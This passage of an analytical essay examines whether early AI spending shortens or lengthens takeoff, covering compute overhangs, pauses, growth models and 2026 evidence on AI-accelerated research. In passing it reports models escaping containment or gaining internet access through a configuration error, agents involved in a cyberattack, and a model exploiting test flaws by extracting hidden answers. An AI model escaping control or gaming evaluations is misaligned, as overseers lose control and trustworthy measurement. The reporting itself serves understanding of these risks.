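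The website's main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards, but other animals had no time to adapt meaningfully. Likewise, an AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips. Quite soon after that, there could be a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. A modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, which suggests that AI could become much more efficient.

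Another objection, which does not depend on thresholds, is that if training an AI takes far more computing than running it, the developer can use the training chips to run many copies as soon as training ends. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training but could run on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. The reader added that a model three times the size takes nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run, so the gap widens as models grow.

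A company can buy every chip on the market for training and still leave an enormous overhang of chips for running the trained model, which is a serious problem for the early-gains claim. Waiting would not necessarily help, since a later AGI would have even more chips available. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends neither course, because it considers people too far from knowing how to make AI care about what its designers want. It calls Altman's argument an "excuse" and argues that his later rush to build hardware showed it was hollow.

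The threshold objection is harder to assess. It depends on AI being able to improve itself a great deal on existing chips, which the model used by Whitfill and colleagues rules out by assumption. Neither an analogy with chimpanzees nor an assumption in a model shows how much algorithms can improve without more computing power.

A commenter on a reconstruction of OpenAI's argument wrote that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter thought companies can bring AGI closer but cannot make it improve gradually once it exists. Another commenter replied with invented odds. In the case where takeoff is fast and AI is hard to make safe, humanity's chance of survival might be 1% if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the case where overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, accelerating might raise the chance from 5% to 50%.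 If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% if companies accelerate and 3% if they hold back.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%. If acceleration raised the chance only to 5.5%, holding back would be better. The calculation also treats all kinds of acceleration alike. Even if overhangs matter, a company that accelerates by building chip factories should expect a faster takeoff. Companies influence how many chips are available when someone makes the discoveries that separate moderately capable systems from superintelligence, though they cannot decide how many discoveries that takes.

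### What happens after a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that pausing AI development would lead to faster and more dangerous progress afterwards. Most proposals for a pause would have stopped developers from training more powerful models but let chip research continue. She noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use the better chips to train much stronger models.

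Belrose did not think lifting the pause gradually would completely solve this, because the chips developers could legally use would still improve faster than they would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule, particularly if countries outside the agreement were catching up. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would keep improving existing models' answers by letting them try many ideas and check their own work.

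In the toy example, the effect of a pause depends on whether chip production continues. Suppose AI companies stop enlarging their training runs in year 2 and start again in year 5, while the stock of chips keeps doubling. If they catch up completely, the takeoff starts in year 5 instead of year 4 and still ends in year 8, so it is a year shorter. If chip production stops for the same three years, the takeoff runs from year 7 to year 11. Its length doesn't change, as with Byrnes's sleepers, and people have three more years to prepare.

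How completely developers would catch up is uncertain. AI Impacts points out that developers learn from experience, so a very large training run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size the year before. Progress also brings in revenue, staff and useful data, which a pause would interrupt. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that less demand from AI companies would mean less investment in chips and in the tools for using them. Much of this work has to happen in a certain order, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as without one. If the final stretch of a takeoff would have lasted a couple of years, a pause would shorten it much only if developers could exploit the overhang within months.

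One reader of that essay disagreed and calculated how large a jump might follow a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would provide 64 times as much computing for the same money. Better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and companies' willingness to double their spending each year would add a factor of eight. Together, these would make the next large training run about 32,000 times as powerful.

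The result is extremely sensitive to the growth rates. The factor of four per generation came from how fast two Nvidia graphics cards ran existing models. Belrose's figure implies that chips improve by a factor of only 2.3 in three years. If algorithms improve by the same amount and spending still rises eightfold, the combined increase is about 42-fold. Much of this progress would also have happened without a pause, so the effect of a pause is to make it arrive more suddenly.

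There is little historical precedent for progress catching up completely after an interruption. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and rapid growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose extremely rapidly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

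The example fits the bottleneck argument well. Engines kept improving during the pause because air forces wanted them, regardless of what happened to record-breaking cars. AI accounts for much more of the demand for chips than racing does for jet engines, so a pause in AI should slow chip progress more. A reader of AI Impacts gave a reason to expect the opposite. Many technologies advance mainly through research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but AI may advance mainly through computing, which would keep getting cheaper.

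Which of them is right could depend on what the pause covers. If it capped only the largest training runs, people would still buy chips to run existing models and play video games, and researchers could keep improving algorithms. Another reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* therefore preferred to delay chip factories, arguing that a five-year delay to a large factory would be harder to make up than a delay to software. Belrose thought hardware research would be much harder to stop politically, because chips have so many other uses. AI Impacts suggests a limit on training that rises gradually instead of one that ends suddenly. It also notes that making computing more expensive slows AI without creating this kind of overhang.

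### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has since paused some of its own training, though for security reasons and for much shorter periods. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its containment environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about its agents' involvement in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about early signs of a critical level of hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model.

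In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also blocked internet access before resuming.

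These pauses are a poor test of catch-up. If a measure of capability doubles every six months, an 11-day delay leaves it only about 4% below its previous path. A gap that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models, so it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI had closed it. The stricter security could also slow later research, which would hide any rebound. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in genetics, where scientists in the 1970s replaced a temporary ban on certain DNA experiments with strict guidelines.

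A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's objection to a national pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". If rivals do continue, the takeoff may start while the company is paused, however fast it progresses after it resumes.

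## What the growth models predict

In the examples so far, chips, algorithms and spending grew at rates set in advance. In reality they affect one another: better AI attracts money, which pays for chips and research, and AI does a growing part of the research itself. Growth models, which economists developed to study whole economies, calculate these effects step by step. Their results differ on whether spending early lengthens the takeoff, and much of the difference comes from how much researchers assume AI will speed up its own development.

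### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy extended Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast of when companies could afford enough computing to train AGI. Bio Anchors assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at steady rates. Davidson made those rates depend on how much people spend on research and how much of the research AI can do.

His model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

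effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling the efficiency of algorithms counts for as much as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³². The takeoff therefore had to cross a 10,000-fold gap.

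The evidence for that number was thin, and he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, for a total of about 90,000 times. A comparison with brain size implied a gap of only 10 to 100 times. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so by what he called a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times the size would gain 120 points. But the comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are, which makes the last tasks much harder to reach than the first 20%.

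At each step, the simulation multiplies the three quantities to get the effective compute in the largest training run, then uses the result to calculate the share of tasks AI can do. This share determines how much AI adds to research on chips and algorithms, and to the economy that pays for them. The simulation then calculates how much each quantity has grown before the next step.

Davidson assumed that investors and other decision-makers would "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, and increase spending faster. In his model, investment in chip research then grows by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and investment in algorithm research by 25% instead of 20%. He used past trends to estimate how much progress this money would produce. Each doubling of the total ever spent on chip research had gone with about five doublings of computing per dollar, while each doubling of the total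 for algorithms had gone with only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

AI adds to research in a similar way. If it does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. Because companies can run many more AIs than there are researchers, output might reach up to eight times its original level before the remaining human tasks limit it. In the model, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, research output grows by a factor of between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

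| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum: 4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, but no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs and help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

AI's help with research shortens the takeoff by more than half. The median takeoff in the simulations is even shorter. This is partly because some simulations assume AGI is easy enough to build that the gap must be smaller than 10,000-fold, and partly because many assume AI research is easier to automate than other work.

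In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson adjusted these results by eye for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps in capability. He gave the following probabilities, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, and stressed that they were not robust.

| Takeoff lasts less than | AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
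| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

At least one of the model's assumptions is now out of date. Davidson was deliberately cautious in assuming that algorithms for training AGI were doubling in efficiency every two and a half years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, the simple sum gives about four years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI with research.

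### Easy AGI and early spending

Davidson's second column seems to count against Altman's "safest quadrant". If AGI takes less computing, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is faster. One reason is that the gap has to be smaller. Davidson thought that AI would need more than 10²⁷ FLOP to reach the 20% level, so the gap could be as large as nine orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, but no larger than four if it needs 10³¹. The other reason, which Altman's critics gave, is that companies would still have plenty of room to enlarge their training runs, so they could cross much of the gap just by buying more chips.

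However, the table compares worlds that differ in how much computing AGI needs, which no company decides. A forecaster who learns that AGI is close should expect a faster takeoff, but it doesn't follow that a company would make the takeoff faster by bringing AGI closer in the actual world.

Davidson also found the opposite relationship. If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, making the takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. The takeoff is shorter in this comparison because the 20% level is harder to reach, so AI starts to help with research later. Here short timelines go with a slow takeoff, as Altman hoped, but the comparison again varies a fact about the technology, so neither comparison gives companies a reason to hurry or to wait.

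To find the effect of spending more, we have to hold those facts fixed and change only the spending. Davidson's simple sum gives a first estimate. Chips, algorithms and total spending together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Companies can add one more, once, by putting a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. If they do this during the takeoff, other growth has to supply the remaining three orders of magnitude, which takes 7.5 years. If they have already done it, other growth has to supply all four, which takes ten years, so the takeoff starts 2.5 years earlier and ends on the same date.

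Altman was right by this calculation, but it leaves out AI's contribution to research, which begins earlier if the takeoff does. That brings the end date forward too, by an amount that depends on how much research AI can do at the 20% level.

### Three overhangs and a fixed threshold

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post written for a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reached the opposite conclusion about early spending. Its writer had expected spending to soften the takeoff but changed their mind after building the model. The model covers a later and shorter period than Davidson's. Its "explosive takeoff" starts when AI can do perhaps 90% of cognitive work, and the key result is the maximum speed of progress after that, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute per year.

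Capability is a sum of logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

A tenfold improvement in any of the three adds one point of capability. Each also has an overhang, which the model treats as a fixed pool of improvements that people gradually use up. The explosive takeoff starts when capability reaches 36 points, whichever pools the points came from, and ends when all three pools are empty.

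The main result follows from the fixed threshold. If companies spend heavily, they reach 36 points sooner, and researchers have had less time to improve chips and algorithms. Companies have then used up more of the investment pool but less of the hardware and software pools. This matters because the software pool is the largest, and AI can use it up fastest once the explosive takeoff starts, since new algorithms don't require new factories.

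The model also counts how many copies of a finished AI can run on the chips that trained it. A company that spends 100 times as much on a training run can then run ten times as many copies, all working on better algorithms. The writer assumed the copies would partly duplicate each other's work, so ten times as many would do only about three times as much research.

This example uses invented numbers to separate the two effects. The pools hold 4 points of investment, 6 of hardware and 10 of software, and the explosive takeoff starts when 10 of the 20 points are used up. Each remaining investment point then adds 1 to the annual speed, each hardware point adds 0.5 and each software point adds 2.

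| | Investment left | Hardware left | Software left | Peak speed | Peak speed with extra AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spending | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Ten times the spending at the threshold | 1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 |

Exchanging one overhang for another barely changes the takeoff speed. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra AI researchers, as it does in the original model. When companies use up the investment pool three times as fast before the explosive takeoff, the peak speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the extra researchers, and from 24 to 52 with them.

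The writer warned that these figures are illustrative and that the relative changes matter more. The figures would be absurd as forecasts. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and possibly 100-fold (0.7 to two orders of magnitude). The writer had spent 33 hours on the post, changed its scope several times and thought it might be wrong in important ways. In particular, it may greatly overestimate the effect of the extra AI researchers, because developers keep finding ways to get better answers by using more computing each time a model runs, which reduces how many copies the training chips can run.

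That last point is also an argument for working on agents. An expensive agent system might give a company ten AI researchers in 2029, whereas a bigger model would have given it 10,000 in 2030. The writer thought the ten would be safer. Open-source developers might help similarly, because most of them can't afford to train enormous models and work on software efficiency instead. A pause that mainly stopped software research would have the opposite effect, leaving more software improvements for AI to find later.

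Early spending doesn't affect the peak speed if timelines are long. Companies would have spent as much as they could before the threshold anyway, so the pools are the same at the threshold whether they spend early or late. This assumes that the spending doesn't speed up hardware research more than software research, or the reverse. If it speeds up neither, the threshold arrives on the same date. Before then, people have stronger models to study for longer. The early-gains claim is about this period, before the "takeoff" in the growth model begins, so the long-timelines case supports Altman's argument even though the peak speed doesn't change.

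Early spending may also be better than the model implies when timelines are short. A commenter pointed out that the investment pool isn't fixed. It depends on the share of the world's AI chips that go into the largest training run, and the supply of those chips was doubling every couple of years. Raising spending quickly gives the pool less time to grow. The writer found the point interesting and said they would try to correct the model. Another commenter objected that a technical speed limit is a guide to how fast AI could progress only when nobody is in control, and that people who coordinated well could go far more slowly.

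The writer checked the result by raising spending growth in Davidson's full model, and the peak speed rose there too. But the check raised spending growth both before and after the "wake-up", and most of the takeoff comes after the wake-up. The check therefore mixes the effect of early spending with the effect of faster spending during the takeoff, and nobody doubts that the latter would speed up the takeoff.

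### When AI does the research

In both models, most of the speed comes from AI improving algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, focuses on this process. Improvements usually become harder to find as a field matures, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. Eth and Davidson concluded that if AI did the research, better algorithms could in effect supply enough extra researchers to overcome the diminishing returns. Progress would then speed up without any more people or chips.

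Economists describe this with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms and *E* be the elasticity of the rate of new improvements with respect to *A*, including the extra research that better AI can do. If *E* is below 1, growth slows as algorithms improve. If *E* is 1, growth is exponential. If *E* is above 1, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement come sooner, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration". Fully automating research does not guarantee this acceleration, because improvements could become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

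Whether *E* is above or below 1 largely determines how much early spending can lengthen the takeoff. Suppose the takeoff requires seven doublings of effective compute. If companies still have chips to buy when it starts, they get one doubling immediately and need six from better algorithms. If they bought those chips earlier, all seven have to come from better algorithms. The first doubling from algorithms takes six months.

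| Each later doubling takes | Takeoff with chips still to buy | Takeoff with chips already bought | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the one before | 17.6 months | 18.4 months | About 3 weeks |
| The same time | 36 months | 42 months | 6 months |
| 30% more time than the one before | 76.5 months | 105.5 months | 29 months |

In the top row, the last doubling is so fast that requiring it lengthens the takeoff by only about three weeks. A company could spend billions of dollars early to use up the compute overhang and lengthen the takeoff by less than a month. In the bottom row, the same purchase adds more than two years. Christiano's clawback could still be large before the takeoff starts, but a strong research feedback loop would leave little time for it afterwards.

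The same applies to using up easy algorithmic improvements early. This leaves AI with harder ones, which slows it down if *E* is below 1. If *E* is above 1 and stays there, AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder, so progress never becomes slow for lack of easy gains.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in terms AI companies could measure. They multiply three responses: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI, and how much better AI adds to research effort. If the product is more than 1, acceleration sustains itself.

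They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing by about three times a year, so they took the first response to be 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort again, which means about 15% more effort for each point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

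The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that using Claude multiplied their productivity by about four. Compounded over 16 points, that is 9% per point. An increase of 15% per point would have multiplied their productivity by more than nine. The true return is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research depends on chips for experiments as well as human labour.

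The average return over those 16 points is reassuring, but the return may be rising. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The return would have risen from about 6% per point to 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has probably been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

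The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite, which includes every stage of development, has algorithms improving tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But if companies have been increasing research effort much faster than threefold, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

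Several other indicators show AI doing more research, but most measure activity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic traces the change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that can write and edit whole files. It reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents went from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

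Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more informative than spending on agents, because a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents without finding any more good ideas. In that comparison, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. In a wider METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, much less than the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

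### Bursts of progress and missing chips

A feedback loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can pick the low-hanging fruit by itself, which may leave people only the apples it can't reach. In that case, AI would use up the easy gains in a short burst and progress would slow again.

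Cunningham and colleagues explain how such a burst might end. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing for that process to almost nothing, the total falls by at most half. Some methods also have a natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, it can at most become twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most where checking whether a change worked takes little computing, and least with designing new kinds of model, where a proper test may take a great deal.

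METR tried to measure how much AI agents contribute to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where results are easy to check. People had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest. This is weak evidence about problems that are easier or that fewer people have worked on, because thousands of hours of human work had already found most of the easy gains in this one.

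A shortage of chips could stop the loop even if AI kept finding better algorithms. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went on final training runs, with the rest used for experiments and other development work. Some algorithmic improvements also help only when the training run is large enough. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If a company has 100 units of training compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect until the company buys more chips. In that case, using up the compute overhang early would slow the takeoff a great deal, because better algorithms could not make up for the shortage of chips.

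AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress could be extremely fast in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and much slower in work that depends on scarce data or judgement. Davidson's takeoff ends only when AI can do every cognitive task. By his measure, it could continue for years after AI had taken over most of the research at the companies that build it, and those companies would be the first to know that this had happened.

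## Whether progress slowed after the investment boom

Spending on AI rose very quickly after 2023. If early spending uses up easy gains, later progress should be slower than it would otherwise have been. Progress through late 2026 is only a partial test of that prediction, because nobody knows how fast AI would have improved without the boom.

### When a slowdown should come

Christiano expected progress to slow once AI companies had bought the existing chips and had to wait for more, but he gave no dates. If new factories take five years to start producing chips, those ordered in 2023 would start in about 2028, and the shortage should be worst in the years just before that.

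The size of the slowdown to expect depends on what would have happened without the boom. Suppose AI gains 8 points a year on some index, and a boom raises this to 15 points a year for two years. AI is then 14 points, or 21 months, ahead of its old schedule. That lead shrinks only if progress falls below the old rate. At 5 points a year, losing half of the lead takes two years and four months.

But suppose companies would otherwise have had the same boom two years later, and gained 15 points a year then. In that case, a rate of 12 points in those later years counts as slower progress, even though it is well above the original 8. Whether the measured rate supports the early-gains claim or counts against it therefore depends on what would have happened without the earlier boom. Still, a rate that stays high for years after the boom is some evidence against a large and early clawback.

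### Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it. With so few models, the size of the change is uncertain, and the 90% interval for the new rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old rate.

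Besides money, another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted scores not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Their release could still explain the bend in April 2024, five months earlier, because the bend comes from fitting lines that have to meet. Such lines cannot show a jump, so a jump in September would move the bend to an earlier date.

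The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

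Reasoning models are hard to separate from the investment boom because both came from company spending. At about the same time, companies began to use more computing power on each answer and on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favour the ones that work. These were neglected inputs that suddenly received a lot of money, so Christiano's argument implies a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

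The burst is easy to find, but the slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and finds that a straight line describes it well. Splitting the period in two gives the same picture:

| Record-setting models | Dates | Rise in ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
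| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

OpenAI, which keeps its own version of the index, later measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two versions may not be strictly comparable, so the extra 2.4 points are weak evidence that progress accelerated further, but better evidence that it did not slow.

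### The speed-up at Anthropic

Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated sharply. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and the results came out in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though METR considered that share very uncertain.

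Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index consists of easily verified tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

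Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. About a quarter of the later gain came from catching up, as Anthropic went from 3 points behind the best model to slightly ahead of its rivals. A company can therefore nearly double its own pace even if the frontier moves no faster than before.

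METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that reading out. If he is right, public scores will show the acceleration only once those models or their successors come out.

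### Time horizons and the limits of the tests

METR's own series uses a more intuitive measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. In the version that METR (2026) released in January, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year and the second by 17. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the exact figures need some caution.

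These numbers led even close observers to underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five hours for the previous leader, released only two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The 95% interval she gave for the new estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is barely above the previous leader's score.

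The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks, and the best models now complete most of the tasks it has. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Cheating also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In METR's next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

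The time horizons are good evidence that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025. They cannot show whether it slowed in 2026, because the best models complete nearly all of the test's tasks, which makes a slowdown as hard to detect as an acceleration.

### Slower growth in real work

The strongest case that progress has been slower than it looks comes from work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark each answer right or wrong. He points to OpenAI's data on the research tasks its staff give to agents. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

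The difference in level is also large. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of only a few hours for this work. METR had estimated 12 hours for a weaker model eight months earlier. OpenAI's agents had still improved a great deal since March, when they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

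OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the agents improved. If the tasks are now harder, the figures understate the improvement. A larger problem is that OpenAI has no comparable series from 2023 or 2024. Naam gives good reason to distrust forecasts that extend METR's line by several years, but his data cannot show that AI was improving faster at real work before the boom, or earlier in it, than in 2026.

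### How much room is left to spend

Estimates that Epoch AI publishes alongside its trend suggest that companies had not run short of chips by the end of 2025, at least for training individual models, so a shortage could not yet have slowed that training.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 126 |
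| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 | 145 |

GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, probably used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 and about an eighth as much as xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 19 points more than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. These compute estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Better methods must explain much of the rise in scores since 2023. OpenAI could have trained a model with about eight times as much compute as GPT-5 without exceeding what xAI had already used.

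The table leaves out the chips companies use for experiments and for running models, and demand for those is rising fast. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, 62% more than in September. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. Agents can thus make up for some missing chips, although running them also takes chips.

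xAI needed nearly $10 billion for one phase of a data centre. At the same price for computing, a project ten times the size would cost roughly $100 billion, and one a hundred times the size would cost roughly $1 trillion, which is at least two-thirds of the value of OpenAI's computing deals in 2025. The largest companies can probably afford the first tenfold increase, but the second would require much cheaper chips or far higher revenue. Companies also have to obtain enough memory and electricity.

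### Will progress slow from 2027?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. One reason to expect it around then is that companies can scale up a neglected kind of training at little extra cost only while it takes a small share of their computing. For example, if a company uses 1 unit of computing for reinforcement learning and 99 for everything else, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 units to 109, but a second tenfold increase raises it to 199.

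| Reinforcement learning | Everything else | Total | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 10 | 99 | 109 | 9% |
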